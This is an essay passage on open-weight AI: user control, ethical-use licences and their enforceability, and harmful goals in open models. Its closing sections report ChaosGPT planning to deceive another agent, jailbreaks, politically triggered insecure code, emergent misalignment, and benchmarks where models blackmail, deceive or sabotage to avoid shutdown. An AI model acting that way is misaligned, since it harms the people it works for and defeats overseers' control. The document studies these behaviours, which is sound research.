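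In the other case the provider itself decided to end access. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, announced that the company would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. The reason it gave was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observes that European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. Cursor's users will still have Grok 4.5, which Cursor released together with SpaceX's AI business. Competition between providers can therefore give users some of the protection that the argument attributes to openness, though it would give less if one government order applied to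 all the providers at once.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks open weights are the only way for users to own an AI, rather than use it temporarily under a company's rules. If AI becomes central to the economy, he suggests, open weights could determine whether people live as free yeomen (small farmers who owned their land) or as corporate serfs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about governments as well as companies. It argues that open models can help prevent top-down control over access to information. It also argues, without estimating the size of either risk, that restricting open models threatens liberty and innovation more than the models threaten security.

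This argument applies mainly to organisations and people who depend on somebody else's model. The wider public also gains if open models spread power more evenly, but that is less certain because the companies with the most computing power may dominate anyway. Alexander himself notes that people with an open model can use it but cannot improve on it as a leading laboratory could. They can keep the model they have, but they rely on a developer with enough money to train the next version and a willingness to release it.

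### Keeping a model running, and keeping data private

A downloaded model still works after its developer loses interest, changes its terms or goes bankrupt. It also lets people process data they do not want to send to anyone else. Both advantages helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when autonomous AI agents broke into its systems and the company wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried leading models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

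The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Their AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the days they would have expected, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

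Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the open model did solve a practical problem for it. Closed providers could solve part of the same problem by giving vetted investigators a less restricted service, but the investigators would still have to send the provider their logs, including the credentials in them.

But a user who relies on no provider gets no automatic fixes, and needs the hardware and skill to run the model. Someone without that hardware or skill will probably use a hosted copy, and so lose the independence and privacy of running the model themselves.

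People whose records an organisation holds may also gain some privacy. If the benefits office runs V4 Pro on its own machines, it does not have to send claimants' incomes and medical histories to a company. Stallman warns that the state can force a server's operator to show it users' data. This is a good reason for a private person to avoid such servers, but avoiding them does not protect the claimants from the state, because the benefits office is already part of it.

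### The people on whom users act

The main objection to the case for openness is that giving users control does not protect the people affected by what users do, and may make them less safe. The benefits office can inspect its model, change it and keep it running whatever DeepSeek does, but it can also use that freedom to make the model reject more claims. A fraudster with a downloaded model has the same independence as Hugging Face's investigators. Of the arguments for openness, only many-eyes scrutiny directly helps people who hold no copy, and it cannot reveal changes that an operator made privately.

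Defenders of openness usually reply that general law, rather than toolmakers, should restrain users. Laws against fraud and negligence apply whatever tool a person used. Legislators answer to voters, and a court hears the accused before it punishes anyone. A company that builds safeguards into its model decides for millions of people, and its filter may block a legitimate investigator because the company cannot verify who is asking. Judges consider a case after the event, when they can find out what the person did and why. Some lawyers add that general rules adapt better than laws written for one technology, because legislators are bad at predicting how a technology will develop. Stallman likewise opposes licences that restrict how people use a program.

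Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, gives a more moderate version of this reply. Mills, a philosopher at MIT, defines guardrails as restrictions that prevent people from misusing a technology by limiting what it can do. He accepts that developers sometimes have a duty to add them, but he thinks an unlimited authority to do so is incompatible with respect for users' freedom. He allows guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse, or as a proportionate way of preventing people from violating the rights of others. People will sometimes use technology in ways that others disagree with, but Mills thinks liberty is worth this drawback.

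The Tang Institute's *Moral guardrails in ChatGPT* reports two examples from an earlier talk by Mills that help show where his line might fall. At that time, ChatGPT would refuse to write a story in which the covid vaccine caused major health problems, and would refuse to help build an explosive device. Refusing to help build the device is easy to justify as protecting other people's rights, but refusing to write the story is much harder to justify, at least when the user is a novelist who presents it as fiction.

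Mills's principle protects both users and third parties, so it does not settle whether developers should release weights. It counts against a closed provider that refuses harmless requests. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its guardrails, including those Mills thinks justified. A developer could reasonably argue that keeping the weights private is the only way to make a justified guardrail last. Withholding them also restricts every honest user, so the decision depends on whether that restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents. The answer will differ between a model that can write convincing spam and one that can help make a biological weapon.

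The argument for relying on general law is weakest when nobody can identify the culprit. The signatories of the July letter admit that modified versions are hard to trace, and a court cannot punish an unknown person or easily reach one abroad. Even a successful prosecution comes after the harm. Compensation may be enough for a fraud victim whose attacker can pay, but it cannot help someone who has died.

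Alexander openly acknowledges this delay. He thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes hacking with open models, because he expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage and then lead to a ban. He says much the same about bioterrorism, because he expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and the first deaths to bring a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. He remains neutral on open weights and wants to give their defenders a chance, although he doubts that open weights can last.

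Another problem with his argument is that a ban can stop future releases but cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. If the model behind the first serious attack is already on thousands of private computers, even a strong government response will come too late to contain that model. Waiting for an attack before banning releases is safe only if the last model released before the ban cannot do much worse than that attack.

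General law is also a poor safeguard when the user is the government. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Financial Express, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled access. The developer of an openly licensed model could not have enforced a similar refusal against anyone who already had the weights. A private company's veto over a government is a doubtful safeguard, since nobody elected the company and it may give way next time. But where the law permits the surveillance, the people being watched may have no other protection.

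The claimants at the benefits office are in a similar position. They could challenge a decision if the law entitled them to learn how the office made it and to have a person review it. They would need the same rights if the office had rented a closed model.

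## The case for writing ethical limits into the licence

Legislators may take years to grant the rights that the claimants at the benefits office would need, and some developers would rather not wait. They release their weights under a behavioural-use licence, which lists forbidden uses. They accept that the model will not count as open in return for some say over how others use it.

### Why a developer might forbid harmful uses

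*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) makes the main argument for these licences. Six of its eight authors belonged to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, which promotes the idea, so they were not neutral. The paper starts with a developer who wants to share a model but fears misuse. Without use terms, the developer must either release the model without restrictions or hold part of it back, as OpenAI did when it first published only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. Companies and governments have issued many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody outside a company enforces them. Legislation is enforceable but arrives late, whereas developers can use a licence at once and enforce it through existing courts.

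A developer also knows things about a model that a legislator never will, and can write them into a licence when no parliament would pass a law about a single program. Contractor and colleagues take the published fact sheet for a weather-forecasting model, which was trained on data from the north-eastern United States and predicts badly elsewhere, and turn it into a clause that forbids forecasts for any other region. They do the same for an image-captioning program that performs poorly in low light, forbidding its use as a visual aid for blind people.

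These clauses are more convincing than the ones about propaganda or surveillance, because hardly anyone would want to break them. A shipping company has no reason to rely on a forecast it knows to be bad. The licence works like a warning label in this case, and may prevent accidents even if nobody sues. Terms aimed at people who want to cause harm need enforcement, because those people have a reason to ignore them.

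### How the terms bind people

Contractor and colleagues include a sample licence, adapted from the permissive Apache 2.0, which shows how the parts are supposed to fit together:

1. The developer claims copyright in the work, so that others need permission to copy it. The licence gives that permission and says that anyone who uses the work accepts its terms, which is meant to create a contract as well.
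2. The recipient agrees not to use the work for listed purposes. The sample forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", making people mistake an AI system for a human, and imitating someone's voice or likeness to damage their reputation.
3. Anyone who passes on any part of the work must include the whole licence, so that the next recipient is under the same terms.
4. If a recipient breaks the terms, the developer may end the licence and demand that they return or destroy every copy.
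5. If the recipient refuses, the developer can sue for breach of contract, for infringement of copyright, or for both.

The sample also lets the developer shut the work down with "disabling instructions" installed in advance. This would achieve little with downloaded weights, because the recipient controls the software that runs them and could remove the instructions. If the switch did work, the developer would regain the power that users had hoped to escape by downloading the model. Another remedy is a public notice. As printed, it would announce that the licensor had broken the licence, but "licensor" is presumably a mistake for "licensee".

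The person harmed has no role in any of these steps. Contractor and colleagues draft another clause that would require a licensee to tell people when the system affected a decision about them. If V4 Pro came with that clause, the benefits office would have to give its claimants an explanation that the MIT licence does not require. But if the office kept quiet, the right to sue would belong to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and the claimants would have to persuade it to take their government to court. A drafter could try to give affected people a right to enforce the terms themselves, but Contractor and colleagues' sample does not.

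### From "Good, not Evil" to Llama

The licence for JSON, a format for exchanging data between servers and web pages, was an early attempt at an ethical licence. It repeats the permissive MIT licence and adds one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues remark that most users can convince themselves that they are not doing evil. But The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)* (2021) recounts that IBM felt obliged to ask the author of a code-checking library for an exemption from the clause. The clause therefore affected a company that was careful to comply with licences, but a criminal would probably ignore it.

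More detailed terms can misfire too. The Do No Harm License excludes organisations that support nuclear energy or warfare, among other things. The Gradient points out that neural networks can help to detect malicious software, and that everyone should want the operators of reactors and nuclear arsenals to have the best detection available.

The Hippocratic License uses binding arbitration to decide allegations that a user has abused human rights. A user who refuses to take part or loses the case forfeits the licence after a three-month grace period. The developers of ml5.js, a machine learning library for beginners, proposed a committee that would maintain a code of conduct and judge breaches of it. A committee can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but the developers acknowledged when asked that a hostile group could try to gain seats on it.

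The RAIL initiative chose specific prohibitions instead. According to The Gradient, a court could apply these more easily because they give users a checklist rather than a philosophical question. The best-known models under such terms appeared in 2022. BLOOM's licence forbids, among other things, generating verifiably false information and predicting whether a person will commit fraud or another crime. The second ban could affect a benefits office that wanted to use the model to flag suspicious claims. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was released under a similar licence in August. Both use the "OpenRAIL" form, which allows unlimited use, modification and sharing as long as the behavioural limits stay attached to the model.

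Meta's Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with an acceptable-use policy, but its licence also protected Meta's business by forbidding the use of Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any competing language model. Meta dropped this ban a year later with Llama 3.1. A developer that sets ethical limits in a licence can also use it to ban uses that are merely inconvenient to the developer, and anyone who wants the model has to accept both.

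For a time these licences spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, counted the licences on Hugging Face and found that 174,163 model repositories had one in January 2024.

| Date | Repositories under RAIL licences | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
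| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence. Only Apache was more common than RAIL, though RAIL ranked fourth when McDuff and colleagues counted downloads. Text-to-image models made up the largest group because so many people had adapted Stable Diffusion, whose licence required them to keep its terms, so the growth does not mean that all 41,700 developers weighed up the ethics of release. The figures are also old, and DeepSeek, a major developer, has since chosen the MIT licence, which sets no ethical limits, for V4 Pro.

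McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and reduced them to 22 restrictions. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differed on medicine and military use. The researchers interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences, one of whom said that licensing was "not our expertise". They conclude that the field needs standard clauses, with some room to adapt them to domains such as health.

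### Stallman's objection

Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, thinks it is a mistake to put ethical limits in licences. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues first that such limits would achieve little. A clause against fraud is unnecessary where fraud is already a crime. A clause against torture would fail because developers can only enforce a licence through the state, and it is often states that condone torture. When victims of US torture sued, courts dismissed their cases because the treatment was a national security secret, and a developer suing over a licence would do no better.

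This leaves out conduct that is lawful but harmful, where a ban might still influence an ordinary company. Stallman answers that people disagree about these very activities. He mentions proposed or imaginable bans on causing pain to animals, drawing Mohammad and experimenting on embryonic stem cells, and he would allow all three activities. He would also reject a ban on military use, because he isn't a pacifist and has encouraged armies to adopt free software.

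He also predicts damage to free software itself. An operating system has hundreds of components that depend on each other. If each author added their own ban, one program might forbid use in meat processing and another might forbid processing any vegetable but spinach, and users would have to check every licence before every task. He thinks most would give up and buy proprietary software.

McDuff and colleagues would reply that standardisation helps, since a few common sets of terms are much easier to check than hundreds of private ones. A language model also has fewer separately licensed parts than an operating system. Still, a developer who combines models under different use terms will probably have to obey the strictest, and the GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, prohibits adding use restrictions to code released under it. In January 2024 Apache was still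 the most common licence on Hugging Face, so the RAIL licences had not replaced the open ones. That is some evidence against Stallman's prediction, though he made it about operating systems, where nobody has tried use restrictions on a large scale.

More fundamentally, he objects to developers having this power at all. People can use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but nobody thinks pen makers should control what their customers write. Contractor and colleagues partly concede this point. They hope that licences will "democratize" the definition of responsible use by letting each developer set limits, and they suggest giving a vote to the people who supply training data, though users would still have none. They also admit that anyone who rejects the terms has to go without the model, and that licences may reinforce existing inequalities of power.

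Stallman thinks developers may choose which features to build, and that they need not write any that lend themselves to uses they dislike. That is good advice for someone writing a text editor, but it helps the developer of a language model much less, because the model picks up general abilities in training. A model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and the wording of the two may be identical. A developer who cannot leave out the harmful ability has more reason to try to forbid its use.

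### Whether a court would enforce the terms

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) raises the most detailed legal doubts, mainly under American law. The first is that a developer may not own the weights. Copyright protects works by human authors, but an automated process produces the weights. Even if the people who designed that process count as authors, copyright does not cover purely functional things, and the weights look like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably does not protect weights.

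Even if a court disagreed with them, the developer would still face the distinction American courts draw between two kinds of licence term. A *condition* limits the copyright permission itself, so anyone who breaks it is copying without permission, which is infringement. A *covenant* is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as conditions. Two years later, in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*, another court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the owner's rights under copyright law. A duty to include the licence with every copy clearly has that connection. A ban on spreading lies concerns what people do with a model's answers, so a court could easily decide that it is only a covenant.

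A licence that relies on contract law alone is harder to enforce. Some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law lets people copy. A contract also binds only the people who made it. If Ann accepts terms that require her to pass them on, but posts the model without them, Ben and anyone who copies it from him can use it without having agreed to anything. If copyright also protected the model, Ben would need the developer's permission whether or not he had seen the terms.

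The same doubt about ownership applies to open licences, but it matters much less for permissive ones. If nobody owns V4 Pro's weights, the MIT licence grants a permission people did not need, and they can keep using the weights as before. A behavioural-use licence on unowned weights could lose most of its force.

Detecting breaches is also expensive, because the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies. Contractor and colleagues suggest writing audits or regular reports into the contract, which might suit a few named business customers but not thousands of anonymous downloaders. They admit that an independent developer could struggle to take on a large corporation, and propose public lists of violations and help from volunteer lawyers. Vague terms add to the legal costs, because both sides would have to argue over what counts as propaganda before they reached the facts. Henderson and Lemley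 cite earlier doubts about enforcement, including the lawyer Kate Downing's 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible*.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over terms of this kind. They thought Stable Diffusion offered a perfect test case because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without consent, which its terms would prohibit. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models. That case relied on a California statute, and the city needed no permission from whoever had released the models.

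Supporters can fairly reply that a licence may be valid even if no court has tested it. Large companies may have avoided court because they gain little by suing their own users, rather than because they expected to lose. Henderson and Lemley themselves expected lawsuits to follow, and thought better drafting might save a small portion of the terms. Legislation can also give a licence some support. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to build hidden markers into AI-generated content and to make their licensees preserve the system's ability to add them. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley would still prefer a statute that forbids the harmful use directly, so that the public does not depend on a company's willingness to act.

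### Llama and the Chinese military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used one of Meta's earlier Llama models to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Some of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a June 2024 paper, they described fine-tuning the model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's acceptable-use policy prohibited military uses, warfare and espionage, and Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. One of its vice-presidents also doubted that the tool could do much, since its makers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue. She may well have been right, but the tool was still built for a use that the policy prohibited.

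Meta could do very little about it. It could end the licence and demand that the researchers delete their copies, but it could not check whether they had. If it sued, it would have to show that they had accepted its terms or that it owned a copyright in the weights. Even if it won in California, it would need to enforce the judgment against part of the Chinese state, which is the situation Stallman describes in his example of torture. A takedown notice to a website would not remove a model from the army's own computers. Meta could have kept its next model closed or asked the US government for export controls, but neither would have taken back the model the researchers already had.

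A closed provider has more options. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because the chatbot broke the company's usage policies. OpenAI only had to close an account, without proving anything to a judge. A banned user may open another account under a false name, so the protection is far from perfect, but a ban is easy for the provider and takes effect at once.

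Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama. Meta could waive its ban on military use for an army it favoured, so the ban had never been a fixed moral limit. People who hope that licences will keep AI out of war are therefore relying on the developer's political choices as well as on legal enforcement.

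### Changing the terms after release

Developers often learn about a harmful use only after it has begun. In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) give the example of WizardLM 2. Microsoft released the model under the Apache licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then, other people had downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not withdraw their permission to use it.

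One proposal is a "modifiable" licence that would let a developer require everyone to switch to a newer version, add a use restriction, or revoke the licence. In the proposal's example, a developer releases a model that analyses how people walk, to prevent accidents at work, and then discovers that someone is using it for mass surveillance. The developer could ban that use for everybody and give users 30 days to comply. Any change would have to be in good faith and apply to all users alike, so that a developer could not use it to punish a rival or start charging fees.

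These safeguards are sensible, but the proposal needs the same legal foundation as any other use restriction. Gagnon and colleagues accept that notices in licence files alone would be unlikely to reach every later copy. The power to revoke a licence would also disadvantage honest users. Hugging Face's investigators could rely on their downloaded model in July 2026 partly because nobody could withdraw it. Under a revocable licence, they would have had to trust the developer not to withdraw it.

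### What use terms can still achieve

Use terms probably have most of their effect inside companies that intend to obey them. Contractor and colleagues observe that corporate lawyers examine the licence of any software the firm adopts, and that the firm then polices itself to avoid expensive litigation. IBM's request for an exemption fits this account. A government office with a legal department may behave the same way. If a licence bans predicting fraud, the office's lawyers could stop a plan to do so even though no statute forbids it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

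The terms can also help to remove public copies, because a website may take a model down rather than argue about who owns it. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright notices to unofficial repositories that hosted the first Llama model. It eventually gave up, after the model spread too widely and recipients began to contest the notices. Takedowns can make a model harder for casual users to find, at least for a while.

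A licence also states what its developer considers unacceptable. Critics can hold the developer to that statement, but the developer can use it as an excuse. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models might harm equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to its acceptable-use policy. Yet Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave the medical, legal and financial advice that their developers' terms restricted. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that unenforced licences could worsen "ethics washing", a show of ethics with little substance. Broad terms can also deter useful work. Midjourney, which runs a closed image generator, once threatened to pursue users who knowingly infringed copyright, but removed the threat after researchers complained that it discouraged them from testing for infringement.

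Ethical conditions can be set outside the licence. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open-source projects that serve development goals, and expects them to meet standards such as "do no harm" as well as to carry an open licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how this might work for AI systems, none of which had yet been certified. The Alliance can refuse its label without owning the weights or suing anyone, and users keep all their freedoms. But a refusal only affects people who care about the label. Someone who has already downloaded a model and means to do harm with it can ignore both the certificate and the licence.

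## Harmful goals found in openly licensed models

Researchers and journalists have documented openly licensed AI systems that pursued harmful goals, whether those goals came from a user, the developer or the training itself. Closed systems have behaved similarly when given the same tests.

### Goals that users supplied

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes videos about machine learning, presented GPT-4chan, which he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had fine-tuned GPT-J, which carries the Apache 2.0 licence, to imitate /pol/, a 4chan board where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. According to *Automated Trolling*, his public dataset included more than 134 million posts.

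Kilcher then ran bots that used the model to post on /pol/ while posing as humans (The Gradient, 2022). They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, until the volume revealed that they were bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it over 1,400 times. Hugging Face's chief executive, in a comment on *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, called the 4chan experiment inappropriate but said the model could stay as long as its documentation carried warnings and nobody could run it from the web page. The company later restricted access and then disabled the model, but by then other people had posted copies elsewhere.

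Kilcher argued that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm, and that GPT-2 or GPT-J could do anything his model could. The Gradient replied that a ready-made model saves work for anyone who wants to harass people, and compared his defence to publishing a malware toolkit and pointing out a few days later that it has no victims yet. Kilcher also denied that he had designed the model to produce harmful content. That may be true of his intentions, but the model did produce hate speech, which his own documentation had warned was very likely.

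He also pointed out that GPT-4chan slightly outscored GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. All three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so GPT-4chan probably scored higher because fine-tuning had erased some misconceptions and made its answers more random. A buyer who looked only at that score would have thought GPT-4chan the most trustworthy of the three.

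Kilcher could do all this without asking GPT-J's developers because the model's licence allowed it and its weights were downloadable. Openness therefore contributed to this case, although the goal did not come from it.

ChaosGPT, from April 2023, is weaker evidence about open models. It was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that splits a goal into smaller tasks and uses a language model to carry them out. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that a user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and set it to run until it succeeded. The program searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device, and tweeted about it to attract followers. It also set up a second AI agent to help with the research, but that agent answered that it was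 devoted to peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the agent, failed, and went back to searching. By the time Vice wrote about it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* notes that ChaosGPT did its planning with GPT-3.5, which it accessed through OpenAI's official service. The open licence covered only the program around the model; the model was closed, and it still complied with the request. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm, but warned that once someone builds an AI that has both, it will take only one person to ask it to cause harm. Agents have become much more capable since then, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 demonstrated.

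Developers now train open models to refuse malicious requests, with partial success. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test of four open models on 194 malicious agent tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did best, refusing 72% outright and giving help that a wrongdoer could act on in a little under a quarter of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 59% and gave such help in about a third. All four models did worse when the material the agent was reading contained a hidden malicious instruction, and none refused outright in more than 9 of 40 such tasks. The test included no closed models, so it gives no reason to think that they would have refused more.

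### Goals that a developer may have built in

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three MIT-licensed DeepSeek models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, and the pattern appeared in both English and Chinese.

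The announcement gives the ratio but not the rates. Four times as many could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, a difference that would matter a great deal to users. The agency's assignment was also political. The White House had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement opens with the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates".

But other results support the finding. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes asking Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some models often stopped discussing the country and recited China's official positions instead. Moonshot AI's Kimi did this in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. When NIST evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model,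 about 26% of its answers in Chinese matched state talking points but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

These models steer readers towards a government's views when readers have asked about something else. The developers probably intended some of this, because Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company that kept its weights private would have to follow the same rules, so the law explains the behaviour better than the licence does. NIST's comparison doesn't separate open models from closed ones either. Its American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence.

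NIST also found that malicious users could easily get the DeepSeek models to help with harmful goals. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a serious weakness, but it shows poor resistance to malicious users rather than a goal that DeepSeek gave the models.

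### Less secure code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike linked security flaws in code written by DeepSeek-R1 to political details in the prompt, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the downloaded model directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt, which told the model whom it was working for, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. With 121 variations and five attempts at each, they collected 30,250 replies from each model. A second language model scored the security of the code, and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 replies.

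According to Lawfare, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no such details, compared with 16% for a Western open model. When the code was meant for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation produced 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 replies, and if the baseline also comes from 250, 19% is about 48. If we treat the replies as independent, the difference is 2.2 times its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves such a figure. That would be fairly convincing in a single comparison, but among 121 variations, one or two would probably show a rise that large by chance. The pattern across variations is better evidence, because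 the subjects that affected the code were ones anybody would have predicted.

CrowdStrike's figures on refusals are harder to explain by chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. R1 prints its reasoning before it answers, and in some of the refused cases it drafted a detailed plan, then replied only that it could not assist. Because the researchers ran the bare model, the refusals must have come from the weights.

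CrowdStrike says it does not know why the code got worse, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training in official values may have led R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that these words then trigger other bad behaviour, including careless programming. If so, the security flaws were an unintended result of DeepSeek's decision to train the model to follow the political line.

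CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme. That version carries Meta's licence, whose limits on use evidently did not prevent the biases.

### Goals that nobody chose

The kind of accident CrowdStrike has in mind is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba publishes under the Apache 2.0 licence.

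The broader effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same, so the models that showed the effect must have learned more than a bad programming habit. One plausible explanation is that code written to trap an unsuspecting user resembles the work of a malicious person, and that training on it makes that person's other behaviour more likely.

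These experiments matter for anyone who adapts an open model. The benefits office might fine-tune V4 Pro on its own past decisions to make the rankings more consistent. If those decisions were unfair in a way the staff had never noticed, the fine-tuning could also damage the model's behaviour outside the rankings. Customers who fine-tune a closed model run the same risk, unless the provider checks their data and recognises the danger.

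### Open and closed models in the same scenarios

None of these cases shows whether harmful goals are more common in open models than in closed ones. Finding out requires giving both kinds the same tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) did this by placing models in simulated companies as office agents, then threatening their position or their assigned goal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, describe that study's best-known result, in which a model with an ordinary assignment, such as serving American interests, blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced.

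Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered that study's three scenarios too few and too contrived, and built 35 more realistic ones for *AM-Bench* with newer models in mind. They based the structure on the fraud triangle, a criminological theory that people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. In each scenario, an agent works through two or three office tasks in one of seven industries. Along the way it comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or take away its data, and an opportunity to respond with deception, sabotage or other misconduct. The threat has no deadline, and the agent has to find it in emails and documents.

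Each model went through every scenario 25 times, making 875 runs. GPT-5 mini judged whether the agent had misbehaved, and its judgements agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 105 runs. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the tests without the threat, without the opportunity, and with neither.

| Model | Weights | Misconduct with threat and opportunity | With opportunity only | With neither |
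|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 62.1% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 54.6% | 35.1% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 36.3% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open, MIT licence | 33.1% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 18.5% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 14.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12.5% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 7.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
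| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved in a third of its runs, which shows that an openly licensed model can have harmful goals. This does not show that openness causes them, since three closed models misbehaved more often, and the best and worst closed models differ from each other far more than R1 differs from the average.

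A single open model is a poor sample, and R1, released in January 2025, is also the oldest model in the table. Newer models did better within the families that Zhang and colleagues could compare. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 7.0% to 0.2% from one version to the next, and GPT's fell from 12.5% to 4.2%. The table doesn't show whether a current open model such as V4 Pro would do much better than R1.

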